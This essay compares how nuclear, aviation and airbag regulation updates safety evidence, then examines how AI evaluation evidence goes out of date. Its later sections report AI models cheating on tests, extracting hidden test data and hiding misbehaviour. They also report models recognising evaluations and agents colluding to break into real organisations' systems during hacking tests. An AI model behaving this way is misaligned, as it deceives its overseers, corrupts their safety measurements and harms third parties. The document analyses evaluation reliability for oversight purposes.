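The inspection results are good evidence that licensees still make mistakes with borrowed data, because different teams found such mistakes and a panel compared them. They are much weaker evidence about how many valves would fail. Inspectors chose valves based on their importance to risk, their margins and the assumptions behind them, so the sample does not represent all the valves at a plant. Even if ten randomly chosen valves all worked, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be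 26 per cent. Violations are also an unreliable count of faulty valves, because inspectors may issue one for a missing record on a valve that works and none for a faulty valve whose records are in order.

Failure rates from before and after the programmes are hard to compare because the meaning of "failure" has changed. Routine tests in the 1980s counted only valves that did not open or close properly, whereas diagnostic tests can also identify valves that are too weak to work in an accident. Better tests could therefore increase the number of recorded deficiencies even while the valves were improving. The closest figure to a baseline is the 8 per cent of valves from the Bulletin 85-03 programme, which was probably too low. The lessons from 2020 to 2022 include no comparable percentage.

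The accident record also cannot show whether the programmes worked, because severe accidents are so rare. Suppose the programmes reduced the chance that a particular valve fails under accident conditions from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, and that each reactor has an accident requiring that valve once in 1,000 years. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have such an accident about once every ten years, and the improvement would prevent one valve failure roughly every 140 years. Even an improvement that large could not be detected in the few decades since the programmes began. Serious lapses can also be missing from the accident record. The valve at Browns Ferry was out of order for nineteen months, and operators discovered the fault only because they needed the loop for an ordinary shutdown.

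## How do other industries write the same duty?

Under the valve rule, licensees largely decide when new evidence requires a change. Three other American regimes specify more of this in advance. Reactor licensees put measurements of irradiated steel into a formula that predicts how brittle the reactor vessel will become. Airlines may not fly a large jet beyond a stated number of flights unless someone shows that its structure will last longer. In the Takata airbag case, the road-safety regulator gave a manufacturer a deadline to show that one of its products was safe.

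| | Reactor vessels | Ageing aircraft | Takata inflators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an update | A significant change in the prediction, or a request to change the licence's end date | The aircraft approaches its limit | A fixed date, the end of 2019 |
| Who pays for the evidence | The licensee | The manufacturer for the first limit, the applicant for an extension | Takata under the order, but largely car makers in practice |
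| Sharing of data | Reports go to the NRC, and plants may pool samples | All operators of a type receive the limit, but not necessarily the test data | Takata reported to the regulator, and car makers pooled their tests |
| If evidence is missing | A general formula fills the gap | The aircraft may not fly past the limit | The regulator may order a recall |

### Reactor vessels

Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle. In a pressurised thermal shock, cold water chills the vessel wall while the pressure inside is high. A brittle wall could then crack, and emergency cooling systems are not designed to cope with a broken vessel.

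Engineers track the change with a reference temperature, which marks roughly where the steel passes from brittle to tough. It rises as the steel absorbs neutrons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* limits its predicted value at the end of the licence to 270°F for plates, forgings and welds that run along the vessel, and 300°F for welds that run around it. A licensee that expects to exceed the limit must take practicable steps to reduce the neutrons reaching the wall. If those steps are not enough, it must submit a safety analysis at least three years before it expects to exceed the limit. It can also heat-treat the vessel to restore the steel's toughness.

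The prediction has three parts:

reference temperature = initial temperature + shift + allowance

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

allowance = 2 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here f is the neutron exposure, in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, and the logarithm is to base 10. CF is the chemistry factor, which licensees look up in a table using the steel's copper and nickel content. The allowance, which the NRC calls a margin, covers uncertainty in the initial temperature (σ₁) and in the shift (σ₂). The value of σ₂ is 17°F for plates and forgings and 28°F for welds. The NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988) explains that the formula combines two statistical studies of samples from commercial reactors.

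Those samples sit in capsules near the vessel's inner wall. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix H to Part 50* requires licensees to withdraw capsules on an NRC-approved schedule and report the results within eighteen months. Laboratory staff break the samples with a swinging hammer at various temperatures to find the temperature at which a sample absorbs 30 foot-pounds of energy. The measured shift is the difference between that temperature and the one for the same steel before irradiation.

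Once a licensee has two or more sets of credible data, it uses them to calculate its own chemistry factor in place of the one in the table. To be credible, the data must come from samples of the steel that limits the vessel's life, kept within 25°F of the vessel wall's temperature. The hammer tests must give a clear result. Results from different capsules must lie within 17°F of a single curve for plates and 28°F for welds. If a capsule includes a reference steel used at many plants, the results for that steel must fit the wider record.

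The new chemistry factor is the one that best fits the measurements:

CF = sum of (measured shift × exposure factor) ÷ sum of (exposure factor²)

The exposure factor is f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f). The licensee also halves σ₂ because it now has evidence from its own steel. The thermal shock rule requires licensees to use credible data whether the data raise or lower the prediction. However, the NRC's 1988 guide, which covers the pressure and temperature limits for normal operation, lets the licensee use either figure if the data give a lower one than the table.

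### One plate, three samples

Suppose a vessel's limiting plate contains 0.20 per cent copper and 0.60 per cent nickel, which gives a chemistry factor of 149°F. The plate's initial reference temperature is 10°F, measured with negligible error. Its exposure will be 4 units by the end of the licence, which gives an exposure factor of 1.356.

The licensee then tests two samples. The sample with an exposure of 1 unit shows a shift of 165°F, and the sample with 3 units shows 220°F. The exposure factors are 1 and 1.291, so the new chemistry factor is (165 + 284) ÷ (1 + 1.666), or about 168°F. Both samples lie within 4°F of the fitted curve.

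| | Table value | Two samples | Three samples, full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry factor | 149°F | 168°F | 181°F |
| Initial temperature | 10°F | 10°F | 10°F |
| Shift at end of licence | 202°F | 228°F | 245°F |
| Allowance | 34°F | 17°F | 34°F |
| Reference temperature | 246°F | 255°F | 289°F |
| Distance below the 270°F limit | 24°F | 15°F | −19°F |

The two samples raise the predicted shift by 26°F, but the smaller allowance offsets 17°F of that. The plate still meets the limit.

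A third sample, with an exposure of 4 units, then shows a shift of 270°F. The licensee can change the chemistry factor but not the shape of the curve, so the best fit to all three samples gives only 245°F at that exposure. The new result is about 25°F above the curve, so it fails the 17°F test and the data no longer count as credible. A licensee that went back to the table value would predict 246°F, although its own sample implies 280°F.

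The rule still requires the licensee to consider plant-specific information, including the sample, when it checks that its prediction is high enough, and to tell the NRC about anything likely to make the figure significantly more accurate. If the licensee kept the three-sample fit and restored the full allowance, as in the last column, the plate would exceed the limit. But a credibility test meant to exclude bad measurements can also exclude good ones that reveal a fault in the formula. Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022) identified this risk in their review for the NRC, *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective*.

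The formula has produced large errors in practice. Samples from the Yankee plant in Massachusetts showed a shift more than two standard deviations above the formula's mean prediction, according to the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity, 10 CFR 50.54(f)*. The owners shut the plant down in 1991 amid doubts about the vessel and decided in 1992 not to restart it.

### Samples that nobody tests

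The vessel rule is much stricter about missing chemistry data than about missing recent samples. A licensee that doesn't know its steel's chemistry must assume 0.35 per cent copper and 1.0 per cent nickel. For the plate in the example, that would raise the chemistry factor from 149°F to 272°F and push the prediction far above the limit, so the licensee has a strong reason to find out. A licensee that lacks recent samples continues to use the general formula or its older data, with no comparable penalty.

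Rudland and colleagues describe how this gap grew. The sampling standard dates from 1982, when regulators expected plants to run for 40 years. It allows a licensee to leave the last capsule in the vessel until the capsule's exposure is up to twice the vessel's expected peak, and then to store it untested. As licences were extended to 60 and then 80 years, some licensees postponed the same capsule each time. At one plant, the latest results covered about 25 years of operation, and the licensee was relying on a single postponed capsule to cover 80. Under a 1997 policy, NRC staff check only that a new schedule conforms to the standard, not whether the delay is technically sensible.

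The delays matter because the formula is least reliable at high exposures. It begins to underpredict the shift at about 3 units, and the underprediction is statistically significant at 6. About 60 per cent of America's pressurised-water reactors would pass 3 units within 80 years of operation, and a quarter would pass 6. About 19 per cent of all measurements also fall outside the formula's two-standard-deviation band, compared with the about 5 per cent expected.

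The NRC staff examined 21 reactors, chosen mainly for their high exposures, and estimated that the chance of a thermal shock causing a crack through the vessel wall was below one in a million per year at each. This is reassuring about the fleet, but Rudland and colleagues warned that the general result was hard to apply to individual plants, and that the formula's error could exceed 150°F by 80 years for a plant with only a few early samples.

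Plants can fill some gaps in their data by sharing. Appendix H allows them to irradiate one reactor's samples in another reactor of similar design, if they have adequate arrangements for sharing the data and a contingency plan in case the host reactor shuts down. An NRC report describes how owners' groups collected weld chemistry and capsule results for the industry, and how the agency built a public database of vessels. EPRI's supplementary programme is intended to produce 27 more results at high exposures, but not until after 2028.

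In March 2022, NRC staff asked the Commission for permission to revise the formula for highly exposed vessels and require more samples. The Commission agreed in July 2025. *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026) reported in June that the NRC had not yet set a schedule for the new rule.

Diablo Canyon Unit 1, in California, is an example of a long delay. According to the NRC, the licensee, PG&E, had withdrawn seven sets of samples and tested three, the last in 2002. The NRC considered the requirements for the original licence met. PG&E repeatedly postponed the next set, Capsule B. The campaign group Mothers for Peace (2025) quotes a federal appeals court that shared its concerns about the delays and noted that the unit's last credible data predated the 2002 test.

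PG&E finally withdrew Capsule B in April 2025, and the NRC received the report fourteen months later (NRC, 2026). Westinghouse tested the samples for PG&E, and the results indicated that the vessel would meet federal standards until at least 2045. Mark Kirk, an engineer hired by a state-appointed safety committee, found the results credible. KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026) reports that the committee still voted in October for more review, because one member wanted proof that the laboratory had handled and tested the samples properly. KCBX, a local radio station, discloses that it receives funding from PG&E.

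The result is good news about the vessel, but it does not justify the delay, because for more than twenty years PG&E had no new measurement that could have revealed a problem.

### Ageing aircraft

In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage in flight, and a flight attendant died. Small fatigue cracks had grown at many neighbouring rivets and then joined up, which engineers call widespread fatigue damage. It is hard to control by inspection alone, because each crack may be too small to find reliably even when the cracks together leave the structure too weak.

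The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limited how long an aircraft could rely on the existing evidence. Under the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), manufacturers had to set a limit of validity for many existing types of large jet, measured in flight cycles, flight hours or both. One cycle is a take-off and landing, during which the cabin is pressurised once. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines the limit as the period for which the manufacturer has demonstrated that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. The manufacturer must support this with test evidence, analysis and, where available, service experience, including findings from taking apart heavily used aircraft.

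The name refers to the engineering data, which stop being valid at the limit. An aircraft that reaches its limit may still be sound, but nobody has shown that it is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limit of validity* requires the airline to include the limit in its maintenance programme and stop flying the aircraft when it gets there. A hypothetical short-haul jet with a limit of 75,000 cycles that makes eight flights a day would reach it in about 26 years.

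Anyone who wants a longer limit can apply to the FAA with evidence that the structure will last. The applicant may have to test a fuselage for tens of thousands of further simulated flights, or dismantle an old aircraft to look for cracks. If few aircraft of a type are left, there may be nobody willing to pay for this work, and operators must then retire the aircraft. Valves outside the JOG programme raise a similar problem, but they can stay in service while the licensee looks for a justification.

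The limit does not replace the duty to act on faults found earlier. In *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), the FAA also tells manufacturers how to handle the maintenance an aircraft needs before it reaches the limit. Such faults can appear sooner than the manufacturer expects. In April 2011, less than three months after the new rule took effect, a hole opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 that had made just under 40,000 flights. Boeing had not expected that type of joint to need inspections before 60,000 flights.

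Accident investigators traced the failure to poor riveting when the aircraft was built. A limit based on tests of properly built specimens could not have accounted for that defect. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directive required urgent inspections of similar aircraft once they had made 30,000 flights.

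### Takata's airbag inflators

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate as a propellant. Years of humidity and changing temperatures could damage the propellant so that it burned too fast in a crash, burst the inflator's metal housing and threw fragments at the people in the car. More than two dozen people have died this way in the United States. Takata added a drying agent (desiccant) to some later designs, but nobody knew whether this prevented the damage or only postponed it.

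In November 2015, Takata agreed to a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Normally NHTSA has to show that a product is defective before it can force a recall. The order reversed this burden for Takata's remaining ammonium nitrate inflators. Takata had until the end of 2018 to show that the inflators without a desiccant were safe, and until the end of 2019 to show the same for the inflators with a desiccant. NHTSA could order Takata to recall any inflators it had not shown to be safe by then.

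Evidence about the older inflators arrived well before the deadline. Three groups of investigators, working for Takata, Honda and a coalition of ten car makers, broadly agreed that moisture, repeated temperature changes and time caused the ruptures. In May 2016, NHTSA amended the order to remove Takata's chance to prove these inflators safe. Takata agreed to recall an estimated 35 million to 40 million more of them in stages, starting with those at greatest risk because of their age and the local climate.

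The 2019 deadline still applied to the inflators with a desiccant. Engineers collected used ones from vehicles, fired some to measure the pressure and took others apart to examine the propellant. They also aged inflators artificially in the laboratory. In 2017, Takata found that the propellant in one design was losing density, although none of the inflators had burst in its tests. It recalled about 2.7 million of them from Ford, Mazda and Nissan vehicles. The order worked well here, because the tests led to a recall before anyone was known to have been hurt by that design.

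By then Takata, the company responsible for the evidence, was failing. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2017 and sold most of its business the following year. Much of the remaining research came from the car makers' coalition, which had hired the rocket manufacturer Orbital ATK, later part of Northrop Grumman. The coalition reported in 2019 that the inflator designs it had studied posed no immediate risk. It had the expertise and access to the inflators, but its members would also have paid for much of another recall.

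In May 2020, NHTSA decided not to require, for the time being, a general recall of the inflators with a desiccant. Car makers agreed to keep monitoring the ones in use. In September 2021, the agency opened an investigation covering about 30 million vehicles. It had not identified a present safety risk, but said it needed to do more work to assess the future risk.

That decision is defensible, since replacing tens of millions of working airbags is expensive and can introduce new faults. But Takata was supposed to show by the deadline that the inflators were safe, and by 2020 NHTSA had evidence only that they were safe for now. An aircraft in the same position would have been given a limit in years or flights. The inflators were put under a monitoring programme instead, with no date after which someone would have to prove again that they were safe.

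### Why so few rules plan for their own revision

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American programmes that regulators had designed from the start to be revised. A programme counted if it committed in advance to re-examining its rules and arranged for research to inform the re-examination. Only about five of some 30 environmental, health and safety programmes did both. The survey was an initial one and its sample was not random, so the proportion is rough, but it suggests that even the limited updating required by the valve and vessel rules is unusual.

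The likely explanation is that revision costs money early and its benefits come late. An agency has to fund research and assign staff years before it knows whether the rule needs to change. Companies that have paid to comply usually prefer that the rule stay the same. A group that won a concession in the original rule risks losing it, so reopening even a narrow technical question can restart an old dispute. Revision can therefore be slow. For example, NRC staff had measured the vessel formula's errors at high exposures by July 2019, and seven years later the agency had no schedule for replacing it.

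Air-quality regulation is one of the clearer cases of planned adaptation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years. When the EPA adopted its first standard for fine particles in 1997, critics attacked the two large health studies behind it. Congress paid for a research programme, and the Health Effects Institute, funded jointly by the EPA and car makers, had independent analysts re-examine the original data. In 2000 they broadly confirmed the findings. The statutory deadline made the EPA return to the standard, and it tightened the daily limit in 2006, but the review took nine years instead of five.

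Dutch flood protection, which Petersen later studied with Pieter Bloemen, has firmer legal and financial support. Dutch law requires the bodies that manage the main flood defences to assess them periodically against current standards, and a dedicated national fund pays for much of the resulting work. The people who find a weak dyke therefore already have a source of money for strengthening it.

*Adaptive Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2019) distinguishes discretionary adaptation, in which an agency reviews the evidence and decides what to change, from automatic adaptation, in which the rule specifies in advance how it will change. The vessel rule combines the two. Credible samples change a plant's chemistry factor through a set calculation, subject to NRC approval, but only the Commission can change the shape of the curve. The calculation quickly corrects errors its designers foresaw, but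 it cannot correct an error in the curve itself.

The aircraft limit is automatic in a different way. It takes effect when the evidence runs out, so nobody has to judge what new findings mean. If further evidence is delayed, the burden falls on whoever wants to keep flying rather than on the public. But the limit depends on having something simple to count that tracks the danger reasonably well, as the number of flights does for metal fatigue. Counting flights would not have helped with the Southwest aircraft, whose joint was defective from the day it was built.

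## How does evidence from AI evaluations go out of date?

Evidence about an AI model can go out of date within months, because the developer changes the system, people use it in new ways, or researchers discover that the test was wrong or too weak. Faulty tests are the closest parallel to the static tests that weak valves passed. An AI model does not wear out as an aircraft does, so it should perform about as well next year as it does today if nobody changes it or its tools.

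### Changes to the system

A developer can change a system by training the model further, connecting it to new tools, or altering its safeguards. An old test result still applies only if the changes do not affect what the test measured. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this reasoning in November 2025 to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves beyond human control. It extended that conclusion to the newer model because it found no risk-critical changes to the model's access to tools, its architecture or the incentives in its training.

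The system can also change while evaluators are studying it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. During those months Anthropic finished training at least one new internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9 because it included unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The difference is small compared with METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

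Outsiders cannot check much of this work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When the review was published, the models were almost four months old and Anthropic had trained newer ones.

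### Changes in use

A test result can remain correct but stop applying to how people use the model. Suppose a developer tests a model as a chat assistant, and a customer later connects it to a company's email and payment systems. The model has not changed, but a mistake that would once have misled a reader could now send money to the wrong account.

Test tasks can also differ from ordinary work even when the test is new. On its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, while most jobs are messier. It found that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with tools) perform much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

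In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap is large and growing, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. By his account, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

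Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's figures reflect how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would leave a gap of three or four times. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI can soon replace a research team, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose a well-defined task and check automatically whether the model has succeeded.

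### How elicitation changes a score

An important part of elicitation is the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model information and carries out its actions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, gives an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September it tested the model on a set of interactive puzzles using two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view from earlier steps.

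ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, since other developers' models might also improve with tailored support. But relying on that score could be a mistake in a safety evaluation. If the puzzles had been a dangerous task with a threshold of 80 per cent, evaluators who used only the standard harness would have placed the model safely below the threshold, while someone with access to OpenAI's features could have raised its score well above it.

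Results also depend on how many attempts the budget allows. Suppose a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. Six attempts would all fail 89 per cent of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 87 per cent of the time.

To improve elicitation, METR first tries different scaffolds on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. Using a separate set prevents evaluators from tuning the scaffold to the tasks used for the final results. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and somebody may still find a better scaffold later.

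### METR's revisions to its time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR gives the model software tasks that range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

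The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted chance of success is 80 per cent on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50 per cent on tasks of about 12 hours, which makes β roughly 0.6. Doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted chance only to 40 per cent, so a success rate 10 percentage points lower on long tasks would halve the model's time horizon, to about 6 hours.

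These curves were flat partly because of a mistake, which METR (2026) explained in March. Its fitting program had applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, which favoured flatter curves. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length, because the suite contains few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, although the recorded successes and failures did not change.

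METR then tried other reasonable changes to the analysis for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR had kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |

In the second row, surprisingly, a better record on easy tasks lowers the time horizon. The model sometimes fails very short tasks, and the fitting program flattens the whole curve to fit those failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

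The private-task figure is lower mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the result showed how much a few tasks can affect the figure. METR was least sure about the adjustment for task lengths. People's completion times vary widely, and the longest times in the data are likely to be overestimates, but METR could not measure the effect precisely.

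All these estimates fall within METR's wide confidence intervals, so they give little reason to think that Claude Opus 4.6 was much weaker than METR had reported. But they show that a developer should not base a decision on whether a model's time horizon is 10 hours or 12. One of the measure's creators said in a note that METR (2026) published in January that many people overstated its precision.

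Adding tasks can narrow the uncertainty. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper confidence limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

The improvement did not last long. METR (2026) reported in February that the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models completed so many of its tasks that it could hardly measure further progress. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

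Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon are not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step could misjudge how close a model is to a threshold.

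In November, METR published a further revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results for public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. But Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newer suite therefore gives reasons for more concern about long tasks with checkable answers and less concern about work that depends on judgement.

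### When a model cheats

In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a forbidden method to improve its result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about hidden tests. The figures METR (2026) published depend almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

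| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work.

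The lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the newer Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

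The safety conclusion thus stood even though the main test had failed, but it depended more on evidence from the developer, OpenAI. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

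SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code to fix it. Automated tests then check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained faulty problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, from which OpenAI chose the 500.

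Even so, many faults remained. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions because they did not match one particular design. One test, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the problem description.

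That percentage covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model lacking it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, so this limit could partly explain an apparent slowdown in progress.

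The audit also found an error in the opposite direction, which makes scores too high. Developers train models on public code, which can include the benchmark's problems and their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These make up about 6 percentage points of the model's score, although it may have solved some of them by guessing.

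Faulty tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified and memorised answers raised them, and nobody knows the net effect for a particular model. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels the older benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It also significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are harder to compare.

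The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, soon had problems too. Pass rates on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it for faults as well. A regulator that had written either benchmark into a rule would have had to revise the rule within a couple of years.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort test results if the model deliberately does badly when its ability is measured, or acts more carefully than usual when its behaviour is measured. Suppose a model would break its rules in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would see it break the rules in only 2 per cent of tests. Running more of the same tests would make this estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 10 per cent.

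A model's awareness that it is being tested is hard to measure. Evaluators can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can ask the model directly, but the question may suggest the answer. They can also compare its behaviour in artificial and realistic settings, but those settings may differ in other ways that affect behaviour.

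METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning and observed substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment. METR did not publish how often this occurred or an estimate of how much it affected the results. The observation therefore makes the model's behaviour more uncertain but does not show that the model is more dangerous.

METR was somewhat reassured because the model's misconduct was fairly obvious. OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which the model tried to hide misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. This is only partly convincing, because a developer that catches clumsy concealment may still miss careful concealment. METR warned that a future model that misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could not rule that out with ordinary pre-release tests and would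 need much deeper access to the developer's internal systems.

### Could a fixed allowance cover these errors?

Licensees add an allowance for uncertain friction to the thrust that a valve needs. A developer could similarly assume that a model is somewhat more capable than its score suggests. However, the 2026 revisions differ too much in size and direction to support a single allowance.

| New evidence | Effect on apparent risk |
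|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's score with OpenAI's own features | Up, by 37 percentage points |
| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | Up, because scores had understated ability |
| METR's review of Anthropic's July models | Up, because they might have crossed a warning threshold |
| METR's March correction | Down, by up to 20 per cent of the time horizon |
| Memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified | Down, because scores had overstated ability |
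| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear, because the estimates differ more than twentyfold |

An allowance large enough for GPT-5.6 Sol would multiply every model's time horizon by about 24, and many harmless models would then exceed the threshold. A modest allowance makes sense for errors whose size evaluators can estimate, such as curve-fitting errors. If a model has cheated or the elicitation was weak, evaluators need to fix the test and rerun it.

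### Tests that caused harm

Repeating a test can be dangerous. Severe tests damaged some valves in the Idaho laboratory's programme, but the damage stayed inside the test facility. In 2026, however, AI models that were supposed to attack simulated targets broke into the systems of real organisations.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI later found that its agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

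On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) also reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

These incidents are evidence about the models, because they show what the models did when the barriers around a test failed. They also cast doubt on the evaluations' results, because an agent that can reach outside its test environment may find information or help that the evaluators did not mean to provide. Its score may then no longer measure the intended ability.

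Anthropic responded by halting external evaluations of its models' hacking ability (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). That protected other organisations from further accidents but interrupted the collection of new evidence. Evaluators could instead use milder tests in tightly closed environments, but these might miss abilities that a model would show only with realistic targets and tools.

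## Which AI rules already require assessments to be updated?

The European Union's rules come closest to the valve rule, because they require developers to reassess a released model when new evidence undermines the case for its safety. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require less, mainly that large developers review their written safety procedures every year and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model.

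### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act identifies these models by a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The people who chaired the drafting of the detailed rules said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules.

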